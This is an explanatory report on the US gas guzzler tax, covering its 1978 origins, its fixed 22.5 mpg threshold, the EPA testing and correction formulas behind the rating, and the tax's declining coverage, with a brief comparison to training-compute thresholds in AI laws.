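# The US gas guzzler tax and its fixed fuel economy threshold

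## What the gas guzzler tax is and where it came from

The gas guzzler tax is a US federal excise tax (a tax on the sale of a particular kind of goods) on new passenger cars with low fuel economy. Congress passed it in 1978, during the oil troubles of that decade, and it has applied since model year 1980. The manufacturer or importer owes between $1,000 and $7,700 on each car that gets less than 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) in the government's test. Pickups, vans and SUVs are exempt.

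Congress wrote both the threshold of 22.5 miles per gallon and the dollar amounts into the statute, and it has changed neither for more than three decades. The tax is therefore a long-running example of a fixed number in a law about a changing technology. That makes it somewhat relevant to AI, because several recent AI laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. How relevant it is depends on details of the tax that are easy to get wrong, such as its dates.

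### The present schedule

The whole schedule sits in section 4064 of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*. Each band includes its lower figure and stops just short of its upper one:

| Combined city and highway rating (mpg) | Tax per car |
|---|---|
| 22.5 and above | $0 |
| 21.5–22.5 | $1,000 |
| 20.5–21.5 | $1,300 |
| 19.5–20.5 | $1,700 |
| 18.5–19.5 | $2,100 |
| 17.5–18.5 | $2,600 |
| 16.5–17.5 | $3,000 |
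| 15.5–16.5 | $3,700 |
| 14.5–15.5 | $4,500 |
| 13.5–14.5 | $5,400 |
| 12.5–13.5 | $6,400 |
| Below 12.5 | $7,700 |

The 22.5 mpg threshold in this table dates from model year 1986. It was the last step in a series that Congress set in 1978, which began at 15 mpg for model year 1980. The tax rates are newer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fact sheet *Gas Guzzler Tax* (2006) describes them as in effect since January 1, 1991, after an amendment of November 1990 doubled every amount but left the threshold unchanged. The amendment also replaced the old year-by-year tables with the single one above, which is probably why people confuse the two dates.

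A *threshold* is the value at which a legal duty or tax begins, here 22.5 mpg, below which the tax applies. A *notch* is a point in a schedule where a tiny change in the measured value changes the tax by a large sum. For example, the tax rises from nothing to $1,000 when a car's rating falls just below 22.5 mpg. *Coverage* is the share of new vehicles to which the duty or tax applies. *Indexing* means tying a legal number to a published series, such as a consumer price index, so that it changes without new legislation, and nothing in section 4064 is indexed.

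### Who pays, who measures, and which cars count

The manufacturer owes the tax when it sells the car, and the statute counts importers as manufacturers. A company that imports sports cars therefore owes it on the same terms as a carmaker in Detroit. A workshop that lengthens an existing car also owes the tax, because section 4064 treats lengthening as manufacture. The company calculates the tax on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Form 6197 and pays the IRS.

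The mpg figure comes from tests and calculations under EPA procedures. It applies to a *model type*, a class of car defined by EPA regulation, and the tax is the same for every car in the class. Manufacturers calculate the mpg figures before sales begin for the model year. A company's total bill comes after production ends, because it depends on how many taxable cars the company sold.

The buyer doesn't file anything for the tax, but its amount appears on the fuel economy label, the window sticker on a new car. The tax is based on a higher mpg figure than the ones on the label, because EPA lowers the label figures to approximate real driving but doesn't adjust the figure used for the tax.

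Section 4064 covers four-wheeled road vehicles that run on gasoline or diesel, which excludes battery-electric cars, and that weigh no more than 6,000 pounds unloaded. Ambulances and government police cars are exempt, and so are light trucks, which according to EPA were a small part of the fleet in 1978 and were used mostly for business. That leaves passenger cars with combustion engines, including hybrids. EPA's *Gas Guzzler Tax* web page (last updated in March 2025) refers shoppers to fueleconomy.gov, where the "Specs" tab for each version of a model shows whether the tax applies.

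### Oil imports and the law of 1975

American oil imports had grown fivefold in less than twenty years, from 1.25 million barrels a day in 1955 to 6.26 million in 1973, on the figures in the Senate Finance Committee's *Energy Production and Conservation Tax Incentive Act* (1977). Domestic crude production had peaked in 1970. So when Arab oil producers embargoed shipments to the United States in the winter of 1973–74, domestic wells could not make up the difference, and prices jumped. Americans used less oil in 1974 and 1975, then more than ever in 1976, when imports reached 7.3 million barrels a day, or 42 percent of consumption. (The second oil shock of the decade followed the Iranian revolution in 1979. By then the gas guzzler tax was already law.)

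Congress first addressed cars' fuel use through Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which it enacted in December 1975 as part of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. CAFE sets a minimum for the *average* fuel economy of the cars a manufacturer sells in a model year. Under the original law, the standards began with model year 1978 and rose to 27.5 mpg for 1985, with substantial penalties for manufacturers whose average fell short. A manufacturer can raise its average by improving its least efficient models, or by leaving them unchanged and selling more small cars.

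The gas guzzler tax applies to each model type separately, while CAFE applies to a company's average. Suppose 28 of every 100 cars a company sells get 18 mpg and the other 72 get 35 mpg. CAFE averages the fuel used per mile and converts the result back into miles per gallon, which gives about 27.7. The company therefore meets a 27.5 mpg standard and owes no CAFE penalty. But it still owes the gas guzzler tax on the 28 less efficient cars, which at present rates is $2,600 each.

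### Carter's plan: a tax with a rebate

President Jimmy Carter sent Congress his National Energy Plan in April 1977, with 113 proposals ranging from home insulation to coal conversion. Time's *Carter's Program* reported that he hoped to slow the growth of American fuel demand through conservation, and to make oil and natural gas last longer by using more coal and nuclear power. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The National Energy Plan* (1977), Carter wanted to build on the fleet-average fuel economy standards of 1975 by taxing inefficient new cars from model year 1978 and giving the proceeds to buyers of efficient ones as a rebate. Such a scheme was later called a *feebate*, from "fee" and "rebate". *Feebates for Fuel Economy* (DeCicco, Geller and Morrill, 1993) explains the idea and recommends extending the existing tax into one. Carter also proposed a standby gasoline tax,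 which would rise by five cents a gallon for every year in which the country used more gasoline than a preset target.

Two government bodies assessed the tax and rebate in 1977 and reached different conclusions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the guzzler taxes and rebates were the only parts of the plan that would noticeably affect the fuel economy of new cars. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *The Fuel Efficiency Incentive Tax Proposal* (1977) concluded that they would not contribute meaningfully to the domestic industry's ability to meet CAFE. The Commission reasoned that a carmaker facing CAFE penalties could already use revenue from its large cars to discount its small ones, and did not need the government to do it.

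The Commission's argument is good if every company will hit the average CAFE requires anyway, because a tax would then mostly change which cars make up that average. But the Commission itself thought the industry might miss the 1985 standard, and CBO also projected fuel economy below it. In that case, a tax on the least efficient cars could help somewhat, and CBO's view looks more plausible than the Commission's.

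The rebate was the proposal's main political weakness because small, efficient cars were disproportionately foreign, which made it look like a subsidy for imports. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet noted that Congress had rejected an across-the-board system of car taxes and rebates in 1975, and that the system would have favored imports. Carter's drafters tried to avoid this problem by allowing rebates on cars built outside the United States and Canada only under executive agreements with the countries concerned. The Commission thought this restriction could conflict with American trade obligations.

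Leaving those agreements aside and assuming equal rebates for all cars, the Commission used an econometric model of car demand to estimate the damage. With both the tax and the rebate, it projected 330,000 fewer sales of American and Canadian cars in 1985 than under existing law, 300,000 more sales of imports, and 23,000 fewer American jobs in car production. With the tax alone, it projected 140,000 fewer sales of American and Canadian cars, 100,000 more sales of imports, and 9,000 fewer jobs. The exact numbers are unreliable because they are forecasts eight years out, but they show why the rebate caused concern. It accounted for most of the projected harm to domestic carmakers.

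### House, Senate and conference

The Commission reported in July 1977, after the House Ways and Means Committee, which drafts tax law, had already rejected the rebate. In the same June 9 vote, the committee removed the standby gasoline tax and delayed the guzzler tax by a year, to model year 1979. One fear behind the vote was that the rebate would subsidize foreign compacts.

The House then passed the energy package, H.R. 8444, by 244 votes to 177, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 481*. By then, Carter's two-sided scheme for cars had become a plain tax, with the proceeds going into a trust fund to pay down the national debt. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Review of the Carter Energy Program* (1978), which is critical of the program, says it passed the House "virtually intact". That may be a fair description of the package as a whole, but not of its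 car provisions.

The House's tax would also begin 3 to 5.5 mpg below the fleet average that CAFE required for the year, so a car somewhat below that average would not be taxed. The tax ranged from $339 to $553 per car for model year 1979, and from $397 to $3,856 for 1985 and later.

In August 1977 James Schlesinger, the first Secretary of Energy, asked on behalf of the administration for a stronger tax that would apply sooner to cars below the national targets. He made the request at the Senate Finance Committee hearings printed as *Energy Tax Act of 1977* (1977). The chairman, Russell Long of Louisiana, objected that the plan required sacrifice through higher taxes without assuring the country more energy. Senator William Roth of Delaware called it "a massive tax increase program".

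Long's committee instead reported a bill in October that relied on tax credits and other incentives for insulation, solar equipment, oil shale and much else. The committee thought these would work better than raising the price of fuel and inefficient cars. The bill had no guzzler tax, even though the committee's report attributed about half of the gap in energy use per person between the United States and Europe to transportation, and noted that European cars got much higher mileage.

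The Senate passed this bill on October 31, 1977, by 52 votes to 35. It began as H.R. 5263, a minor House bill about import duties on bicycle parts. The Senate replaced that text with its own energy provisions and attached the House's energy taxes as a second title, so that a conference committee (members of both chambers who settle a common text) could bargain over both. This kept the guzzler tax alive. The conference report, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Energy Tax Act of 1978* (1978) on October 11, 1978, lists the Senate's position on the tax as "No provision" and adopts most of the House version.

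The conferees did soften it:

- They dropped the tax for model year 1979 and moved the House's mileage lines back a year, so that each applied one model year later.
- From model year 1983 on they also lowered the line by 1 mpg. The tax now began 4 to 6.5 mpg below the CAFE average.
- They rounded the amounts to the nearest $50 and cut the lowest ones for the first three years. For 1986 and later the range was $500 to $3,850.
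- They narrowed the class of taxable vehicles, exempting emergency vehicles and everything that federal rules then treated as a nonpassenger automobile.
- Manufacturers of fewer than 10,000 cars a year could ask the Treasury for an easier schedule. Congress repealed this in 1990.
- The trust fund for the national debt disappeared.

These changes produced the 22.5 mpg threshold. The House's threshold for 1985 and later must have been 23.5 mpg, 4 mpg below the CAFE standard of 27.5, because the conferees lowered it by 1 mpg and delayed it by a year. The conference report contains a mistake on this point. Its explanatory statement gives the lowest taxed band for 1986 as 22.5 to 23.5 mpg, but the bill text in the same document, which became law, sets the tax at zero from 22.5 mpg upward. The band in the explanatory statement appears to be left over from the House schedule.

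The gas guzzler tax is section 201 of the U.S. Congress' *Energy Tax Act of 1978* (1978), one of five acts that made up the National Energy Act. Carter signed the bill on November 9, 1978, more than eighteen months after he proposed his energy plan. The Department of Energy's *National Energy Act* fact sheets label the Energy Tax Act "tax credits", which describes most of its contents.

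## What the tax measures and how a car gets its rating

The 22.5 mpg threshold in section 4064 applies to a laboratory result. The *tax rating* is the combined city and highway figure calculated under EPA's rules for the tax. The *label rating* is the lower figure on the window sticker. Both ratings start from the same two tests.

### The laboratory test

Carmakers run the tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. The car stays in place while its wheels turn the rollers, and the driver follows one prescribed course for the city test and another for the highway test. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) explains that the laboratory captures the exhaust and uses the amounts of several gases in it to calculate how much fuel the engine burned. One test can therefore measure both fuel economy and emissions, and section 4064 requires EPA to combine the two tests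 where practicable.

To simulate the air resistance and friction a car meets on the road, the laboratory sets a power absorption unit on the rollers to match the power the car needs to hold a steady 50 miles per hour. Chief Judge Wald (1987), in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas*, noted that such a setup can't fully duplicate the open road but gives consistent, repeatable results.

The dynamometer also simulates the car's weight, in steps. Each car has an "equivalent test weight", and EPA groups those weights into broader "inertia weight classes". For example, cars tested at 1,750 and 1,875 pounds both belong to the 1,750-pound class, according to a table reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance material. The tax formula also uses these classes.

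### From two results to one

The statute weights the city result at 55 percent and the highway result at 45 percent. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, combine them with a harmonic average:

combined mpg = 1 / (0.55 / city mpg + 0.45 / highway mpg)

A car that gets 19 mpg in the city test and 29 in the highway test uses 2.89 gallons over 55 city miles and 1.55 gallons over 45 highway miles. That makes 4.45 gallons for 100 miles, or 22.49 mpg. An ordinary weighted average of 19 and 29 would give 23.5, which is too high because it doesn't account for the extra fuel used in each city mile.

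The tax rules round to the nearest tenth, so 22.49 mpg becomes 22.5 and no tax is due. At 22.4, the manufacturer would owe $1,000 on each car sold. One more step comes before the rating is final, and it usually helps the manufacturer slightly.

### Keeping the results comparable with 1975

Section 4064 requires EPA to use its model year 1975 test procedures "or procedures which yield comparable results". The CAFE law has the same requirement. Congress had ordered carmakers to double the average fuel economy of new cars by 1985, and according to Wald, it wanted the increase to be real, not the result of changed laboratory methods.

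In 1979 General Motors and Ford complained that new laboratory procedures had lowered their measured fuel economy. A court sent the matter back to EPA, which adopted corrections for CAFE in 1985. The corrections accounted for changes in how laboratories measured distance, grouped cars by weight, controlled the dynamometer, adjusted for humidity and sampled exhaust, as well as changes in test fuel and engine oil.

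EPA's regulation on the tax, 40 CFR 600.513-08, applies a very similar correction to each model type. With its terms collected, the formula is:

adjusted mpg = FE × [c + (0.4487 + 0.5556a) / (0.45 + 0.55a)] + IW

- FE is the combined mpg from the harmonic average, before correction.
- The letter a stands for highway mpg divided by city mpg. For the example car it is 29/19, or about 1.526.
- The letter c is a fixed adjustment factor, 0.0013 for model year 1986 and later.
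- IW is a correction for weight classes, which can raise a rating but never lower it.

The fraction is an average of two constants, about 1.010 for the city test and 0.997 for the highway test, weighted by the share of fuel the car burns in each. The formula therefore raises the city part of the result by 1.0 percent and lowers the highway part by 0.3 percent, and it also adds 0.13 percent to the whole. The example car burns about 65 percent of its fuel in the city test, so its rating rises by 0.7 percent, from 22.49 to 22.6.

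For each model type, the IW term adds 0.0092917 times the mpg of the versions in the 3,000-pound inertia weight class, multiplied by their share of sales. It subtracts 0.0035123 times the mpg of the versions with a 4,000-pound equivalent test weight, also multiplied by their share. If the result is negative, the term is zero. A model type entirely in the 3,000-pound class gains about 0.2 mpg near the threshold, and one with no cars in that class gains nothing.

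The corresponding CAFE formula, in eCFR's *Calculation of average fuel economy*, has the same coefficients except that c is 0.0014, so the tax formula presumably corrects for the same laboratory changes. These small corrections can determine whether a car owes tax. If a car has the same ratio of highway to city mpg as the example, an uncorrected result of 22.30 becomes 22.45 after correction, which rounds to 22.5 and saves the manufacturer $1,000 per car.

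### Which changes need a correction

It isn't always obvious whether a new test procedure distorts the results or measures a real improvement. Wald's court had to decide which was true of two changes to the CAFE tests, after consumer and environmental groups argued that EPA had corrected only for the changes that hurt manufacturers.

One was the "coastdown" method, which EPA accepted from 1976. The tester lets a car slow down on a road or track, records how quickly it loses speed, and sets the dynamometer to match. This gives a streamlined car credit for its lower air resistance. In 1975 most manufacturers had used a table based on weight, although a method that gave credit for aerodynamics was already available. The court agreed with EPA that no correction was due, because a streamlined car uses less fuel on the road.

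The other change concerned worn-in test cars. Engines and other parts run more freely after some use, so a car's fuel economy improves over its first miles. Most test cars in 1975 had been driven about 4,000 miles, but EPA later allowed up to 10,000 to save manufacturers the cost of extra cars. Ratings went up without any improvement in the cars on sale. EPA wanted to correct this only for future model years, and the court told it to reconsider past years as well. (The court later vacated the decision, then reinstated it on rehearing.)

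A more recent dispute over the test fuel directly involved the gas guzzler tax. Ethanol holds less energy per gallon than gasoline, so a car gets fewer miles per gallon on a blend of the two. EPA corrects for such differences with a sensitivity factor. At a factor of 1.0, a fuel with 3 percent less energy lowers mpg by 3 percent. At 0.6, EPA's value since 1986, it lowers mpg by 1.8 percent. In 2024 EPA set a value of 0.81 for a planned move to test fuel with 10 percent ethanol. Farm and fuel groups sued, arguing that the true value for modern engines was close to 1.0 and that EPA's lower number would understate fuel economy.

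Judge Smith (2025), in *Texas Corn Producers versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, vacated the new value. EPA had calculated it from only ten cars, whose values ranged from 0.44 to 1.05, and had not answered detailed criticism of the sample. By the plaintiffs' figures, the difference between 0.81 and 1.0 changed measured fuel economy by about 0.52 percent. At the tax threshold that is 0.12 mpg, enough to move a few model types into a higher band. EPA correctly pointed out that few cars are subject to the tax and even fewer are at the edge of a band, but Smith read the "comparable results" requirement as forbidding any change to the tax's stringency through the test.

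As fuels and equipment change, EPA has to keep correcting the results of the 1975 test so that they stay on the same scale.

### The label rating

EPA doesn't tie the fuel economy label to 1975 methods. According to Sallee and Slemrod, the label before 1986 showed the test results rounded to whole numbers. Drivers consistently reported lower mileage, so EPA began multiplying the city result by 0.90 and the highway result by 0.78. The example car's ratings fell from 19 city and 29 highway to 17 and 23, or 19 combined.

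In 2008 EPA changed the method again. The Energy Department's Vehicle Technologies Office's *New Cars Purchased with Low Fuel Economy Ratings Continue to be Assessed* (2021) notes that the label now draws on three driving cycles besides the city and highway ones, plus an on-road adjustment. A manufacturer can run all five for a model. Many models also qualify for a shortcut in eCFR's *Calculation of fuel economy and CO2 emission values for labeling*, which estimates the five-cycle figures from the original two tests. In gallons per mile, the present equations are:

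label city = 0.004091 + 1.1601 × test city

label highway = 0.003191 + 1.2945 × test highway

For the example car, 19 mpg in the city test is 0.0526 gallons per mile. The equation turns this into 0.0651, or 15.3 mpg, and the same steps reduce 29 on the highway to 20.9. The unchanged car has therefore had three different labels:

| Label method | City | Highway | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 19 | 29 | 22 |
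| 1986 to 2007 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Present shortcut | 15 | 21 | 17 |

The car's tax rating under the present formula stays at 22.6 mpg, so no tax applies, though a shopper who compares the 17 mpg on today's sticker with the tax schedule might expect to pay $3,000.

### What the fixed test gains and loses

The same table shows the main advantage of a fixed test. If Congress had tied the present tax schedule to the label rating, the first change of method would have raised the tax on this car to $2,100 and the second to $3,000, with no change to the car and no vote. Because EPA corrects the tax rating back to 1975, a rating of 22.5 means roughly the same thing for a 1986 car as for a 2026 car, so carmakers can plan around it.

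The main drawback of using uncorrected test results is that they are less realistic. EPA acknowledged in *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles*, the proposal that led to the present label, that the underlying tests did not fully represent real driving. For the example car, the present label method gives 17.4 mpg before rounding, 22 percent below the uncorrected test result. The 22.5 mpg threshold is therefore more lenient than it sounds, because a car can meet it while getting fewer miles per gallon in real driving.

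The gap matters because it varies from car to car, so no single threshold on the test scale can match the same real-world level for all of them. The shortcut equation lowers a city result of 19 mpg by 19 percent and a result of 50 mpg by 27 percent. The two old cycles also don't measure some improvements at all. For model years from 2017, the CAFE formula in the eCFR adds credits for efficient air conditioning and for "off-cycle" technologies, whose savings the standard tests don't fully capture. The tax formula has no such credits, so a more efficient air conditioner can save drivers fuel and improve a company's CAFE average without changing the car's tax rating.

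### One rating for many versions

The tax rating applies to a model type, which can include cars with quite different test results. A "base level" is a combination of engine, weight class and transmission class. eCFR's *Calculation of FTP-based and HFET-based fuel economy, CO2 emissions* requires manufacturers to average the tested versions within each base level, then average the base levels into one figure for the model type. Both averages are harmonic and give more weight to versions with higher projected sales.

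The tax on a car can therefore depend on how well the manufacturer expects other versions to sell. Suppose a model type has a lighter version that gets 23 mpg and a heavier one that gets 21. If the manufacturer expects to sell equal numbers of each, the average is just under 22 mpg, and the manufacturer owes $1,000 on every car, including the lighter ones. If it expects the lighter version to make up 80 percent of sales, the average is 22.6 mpg and it owes nothing, even on the heavier cars, which would be taxed $1,300 each if they were rated on their own.

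Manufacturers have some control over the grouping. They can make a more efficient version its own model type if they test it separately and give it a distinct name, which must appear on both the car and its label. This can free the efficient version from the tax, but it also lowers the average for the versions left in the original group.

### Hybrids, plug-in hybrids and electric cars

The tax doesn't apply to battery-electric cars because the statute counts only gasoline and diesel as fuel. The Treasury can add other products of petroleum or natural gas by regulation if it finds that doing so is consistent with the need to conserve energy. Electricity is not such a product, so extending the tax to these cars would take an act of Congress. EPA's general fuel economy regulations in the eCFR list electricity as a fuel, but they don't change the definition in the tax statute.

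An ordinary hybrid gets all its energy from the fuel tank. Its battery and motor recover some energy that the car would otherwise waste, which raises its mpg in the test. A sports car that would owe the tax with a conventional engine may avoid it as a hybrid.

Plug-in hybrids are harder to rate because they get part of their energy from the grid. The label rules require testing them both with a discharged battery and starting from a full one, converting the electricity to an equivalent amount of gasoline, and combining the results. EPA's tax regulation counts only the gasoline mpg of cars that can run on gasoline and either alcohol or natural gas, but it has no rule for plug-in hybrids.

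The choice could determine whether a plug-in hybrid is taxed. If the car gets 20 mpg on gasoline and covers half its miles on grid electricity, its rating by analogy with the other two-fuel cars would be about 20 mpg, and the tax would be $1,700. But section 4064 defines fuel economy as miles traveled per gallon of fuel, and electricity isn't a fuel under the statute. Read literally, that definition would give the car 40 mpg and no tax, though the analogy seems closer to the purpose of the regulation.

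### Performance and inputs

Mpg measures performance, in this case how far a finished car travels on a gallon of fuel. An input measure would count what went into making the car, such as hours of engineering. Some vehicle taxes use a feature that falls between the two, such as engine size. Sallee and Slemrod mention that Britain based its annual car tax on engine size until 2001, then switched to carbon dioxide emissions. Engine size is correlated with fuel use, but two engines of the same size can burn quite different amounts.

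If engineers find a way to build a more efficient engine for the same money, the car's mpg rises and the tax may no longer apply to it. The threshold still represents the same fuel use in the same test, about 4.4 gallons per 100 miles. If the threshold were set in engineering hours instead, the same number of hours would now produce a better car, so the threshold would no longer represent the performance legislators had in mind when they chose it.

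Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is an input in this sense. Developers who find better training methods can get a more capable model from the same amount of compute. Progress in car engineering changes how many cars fall below 22.5 mpg, but that figure still represents the same fuel economy.

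## How the threshold rose to 22.5 mpg, stopped, and lost coverage

The threshold of the gas guzzler tax rose every year between model years 1980 and 1986, on a schedule Congress set in 1978. An unchanged car model that was not taxed in 1980 could be taxed $1,300 in 1986.

After 1986 the threshold stayed at 22.5 mpg. For nearly two decades, the average new car's fuel economy barely improved, and more models were taxed than in the 1980s. From about 2004, fuel economy improved steadily until hardly any cars fell below the threshold.

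### The timetable from 1980 to 1986

The tax amounts below come from the year-by-year schedule in Sallee and Slemrod. The CAFE standards come from DieselNet's *USA*, an online summary of American fuel economy rules.

| Model year | Tax due below (mpg) | CAFE standard for cars (mpg) | Lowest and highest tax | Tax on a car at 18.0 mpg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 15.0 | 20.0 | $200–$550 | $0 |
| 1981 | 17.0 | 22.0 | $200–$650 | $0 |
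| 1982 | 18.5 | 24.0 | $200–$1,200 | $200 |
| 1983 | 19.0 | 26.0 | $350–$1,550 | $350 |
| 1984 | 19.5 | 27.0 | $450–$2,150 | $600 |
| 1985 | 21.0 | 27.5 | $500–$2,650 | $800 |
| 1986 | 22.5 | 26.0 | $500–$3,850 | $1,300 |

The threshold rose by half in six years, but unevenly. It went up by 2 mpg in 1981 and by only 0.5 mpg in 1983. The 1983 increase would have been 1.5 mpg if the House and Senate conferees hadn't lowered the threshold by 1 mpg from that year on.

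The car in the last column began to owe tax in 1982, when the threshold passed 18.0 mpg. Its bill then grew every year because it was further below the threshold and Congress had also scheduled higher amounts.

The tax threshold was always well below the CAFE standard, and for a while the gap widened. The conferees had lowered the threshold and delayed it by a year while CAFE kept rising, so the gap reached 7.5 mpg in 1984. By 1986 it was down to 3.5 mpg, partly because the CAFE standard for cars fell from 27.5 to 26.0 mpg that year. The standard returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990.

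The final threshold of 22.5 mpg was ambitious when Congress chose it, because the average new car didn't reach it. The appendix to EPA's *Light-Duty Automotive Technology and Fuel Economy Trends* (2007) lists an average of 19.9 mpg for model year 1978, based on laboratory results and the same weighting of city and highway driving that the tax uses. Under the 1986 table, a car at 19.9 mpg would have owed $850.

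Carmakers also had years of notice. Sallee and Slemrod point out that companies decide on a car's weight, shape, engine and transmission several years before the official tests. An engineer who started work on a 1986 car in 1979 could look up the threshold that would apply to it.

### Scheduled, indexed and static thresholds

A *scheduled* threshold changes on dates and by amounts that legislators set in advance, and it stops changing when the schedule ends. An indexed threshold keeps changing for as long as someone publishes the data series it is tied to. A *static* threshold stays at one number until legislators amend it.

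The gas guzzler threshold rose on a schedule through model year 1986 and has not changed since. Congress did not have to vote to stop the increases, because the last of the original tables applied to model year "1986 and later", according to the amendment notes to *§ 4064* of the Internal Revenue Code.

Congress therefore set all six increases in a single decision in 1978, using a forecast that covered eight years, and it never made another forecast. The increases aren't evidence that Congress once kept the threshold up to date and later lost interest.

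A scheduled threshold depends on that kind of forecast. Legislators in 1978 could reasonably guess the fuel economy of 1986 cars because CAFE already set a target for 1985 and carmakers were working toward it. They had no comparable basis for guessing what cars would achieve in 2006 or 2026.

Congress has had several chances to raise the number since then, because it has amended section 4064 four times:

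- In October 1986 it changed the 6,000-pound limit for taxable cars from loaded to unloaded weight, which brought heavier cars under the tax. The change applied retroactively to the start of the tax, except for certain station wagons of model years 1985 and 1986 with more than six seat belts.
- In November 1990, besides doubling the amounts, it removed the weight limit for limousines, so that even the heaviest ones owed tax.
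- In 1994 it updated a cross-reference.
- In 2005 it restored the weight limit for limousines.

Congress has revised which vehicles the tax covers and once revised the tax amounts, but no bill to raise the threshold has become law. DeCicco and colleagues' 1993 proposal to extend the tax into a feebate didn't become law either.

The 1990 amendment was the most obvious opportunity to raise the threshold, because Congress was rewriting the whole tax table. But there was little reason to raise it based on fuel economy, since the average new car had gone from 27.9 mpg in 1986 to 27.8 in 1990. Inflation had reduced the value of the tax amounts, so it made some sense to raise only those.

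### The threshold and the average new car

One way to see how strict the threshold has been is to divide it by the average laboratory result for new cars. The averages below are EPA's:

| Model year | Threshold (mpg) | Average new car (mpg) | Threshold as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 15.0 | 23.5 | 64% |
| 1983 | 19.0 | 25.9 | 73% |
| 1986 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 81% |
| 1991 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 80% |
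| 2004 | 22.5 | 28.9 | 78% |
| 2007 | 22.5 | 29.4 | 77% |

The averages are raw laboratory results. The corrections that keep test results comparable with 1975 typically add 0.2 to 0.5 mpg for a car, which would lower each percentage by about one point. The 2007 figure relies on sales projections.

While the timetable was running, the threshold rose faster than the average new car's fuel economy and became much stricter. Over the next twenty years or so, little changed. The average new car improved by only 1.5 mpg between 1986 and 2007, and the threshold slipped from 81 to 77 percent of the average. In 2004, a legislator would have had trouble using these numbers to argue that new cars had improved enough to make the threshold outdated.

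Engineers kept improving engines in those years. A carmaker can use a more efficient engine to save fuel, or to offer a heavier or faster car that burns the same amount. Fuel economy hardly changed, so most of the progress probably went into weight and power. In its latest annual report on fuel economy trends, EPA (2026) lists rising horsepower relative to weight among the changes in new vehicles since 1985. The law gave carmakers little reason to choose differently, because the CAFE standard for cars was 27.5 mpg in both 1990 and 2005.

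EPA estimates that new vehicles of model year 2024 average a record 27.2 mpg in real-world driving, 41 percent more than in 2004. That figure isn't directly comparable with the laboratory-based threshold. But EPA also reports that its real-world estimate is now 74.3 percent of the laboratory result, down from 85.2 percent in 1975. Dividing 27.2 by 0.743 gives a laboratory average of 36.6 mpg.

Part of that comes from vehicles that run on grid electricity. Without battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, EPA's real-world average for 2024 was 25.6 mpg, or around 34 mpg in the laboratory. (The exact figure is probably a little lower, because the ratio tends to be higher for less efficient vehicles.)

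This estimate of 34 mpg includes pickups and SUVs, which lower the average. Combustion cars alone almost certainly average more, so the threshold is now at most about two-thirds of their average. That is roughly the same share as in 1980 and 1981, or lower.

A more exact comparison, using cars alone, is difficult because EPA and the tax define cars differently. For model year 2011, federal regulators moved many small two-wheel-drive SUVs from the truck class to the car class, and EPA applied the new classes to its whole series back to 1975. The tax still uses the definitions in force in November 1978, so EPA's current averages for "cars" include vehicles that the tax exempts.

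### How many models owe the tax

Average fuel economy is also an incomplete measure, because the tax applies only to the least efficient cars. The average could rise while a group of sports cars stayed at 15 mpg. Counts of taxed models measure the tax's reach more directly.

Sallee and Slemrod obtained the IRS's list of every taxed model from 1980 to 2009. Of its 1,476 entries, 255 are from 1980 to 1990 and 1,221 are from 1991 or later. That is an average of about 23 taxed models a year before 1991 and 64 a year afterwards, so the annual list grew after the threshold stopped moving.

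The increase seems to have started before 1991. Sallee and Slemrod matched the list to sales data, and their sample sizes imply at least 104 taxed models from 1988 to 1990, or about 35 a year. That leaves at most 151 for the previous eight years, or about 19 a year.

The list may have grown for several reasons. The threshold was lower until 1986, so fewer cars fell below it. The 1990 repeal of the easier rules for small manufacturers probably added some low-volume sports cars. Carmakers may also have offered more versions of the same expensive cars, each with its own entry. Nothing in the list suggests that the fixed threshold became less effective during the 1990s.

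Sallee and Slemrod also used EPA test data to identify cars that did not owe the tax. For 1999 to 2007, they counted 608 taxed cars and 5,422 untaxed ones, so about 10 percent of the cars in the data were taxed. For 2008, they report 77 taxed configurations (combinations of engine and transmission) out of 1,248, or 6 percent. Coverage didn't necessarily fall, because the 1,248 may include light trucks. The count of 77 is higher than the 1999 to 2007 average of 68 a year.

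The tax covers a much smaller share of sales than of models. Sallee and Slemrod describe the affected cars as mostly expensive, high-performance models that sell in small numbers. They don't give a sales share for the United States, but they report that a similar Canadian tax, introduced in 2007, applied to 15 percent of configurations and only 2 percent of sales in model year 2008.

The American tax raised about $172 million in 2008. At $1,000 to $7,700 per car, that is roughly 22,000 to 172,000 cars. If the tax averaged $2,000 per car, it applied to about 86,000 cars, or about 1,100 for each of the 77 taxed configurations.

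Even the upper limit of 172,000 for 2008 would be only 5 percent of American car sales in 2021. *Transportation Energy Data Book* (Davis and Boundy, 2022) puts those sales at 3.35 million, after years in which buyers had been moving to trucks.

There is less evidence for later years. EPA's lists of taxed vehicles run to seven pages for each model year from 2005 to 2009, five for each from 2010 to 2012, and four each for 2013, 2014 and 2016. This suggests that fewer models were taxed, although a layout change could also explain it. In 2021 the Vehicle Technologies Office still described most of the taxed models as sports or luxury cars.

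Tax receipts would be a more direct check, and the IRS's *SOI tax stats* page lists excise tax totals by type of tax through fiscal year 2025. Gas guzzler receipts are unusually easy to interpret because the tax amounts are fixed, so receipts change only with the number of taxed cars and how far those cars are below the threshold.

### Did the tax itself reduce its coverage?

Low coverage could mean that the tax worked. If every carmaker improved every car to 22.5 mpg to avoid the tax, nobody would pay it, but the threshold would still affect how companies design cars. Low coverage could also mean that cars improved for other reasons and the threshold no longer matters.

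There is good evidence that carmakers make small changes to their cars to lower the tax. Sallee and Slemrod found more cars with ratings just high enough to qualify for a lower tax than chance would explain. But these cars need only small adjustments, so the finding is little help in estimating how many large, inefficient cars the tax kept companies from building.

The timing makes it unlikely that the tax caused most of the early improvement. The average new car went from 15.8 mpg in 1975 to 20.3 in 1979, before anyone owed the tax. The average reached 23.5 mpg in 1980, when the tax applied only below 15 mpg and the highest amount was $550. Congress had passed the tax only in November 1978, which left carmakers little time to redesign cars for model year 1980, even if they were preparing for the higher thresholds to come.

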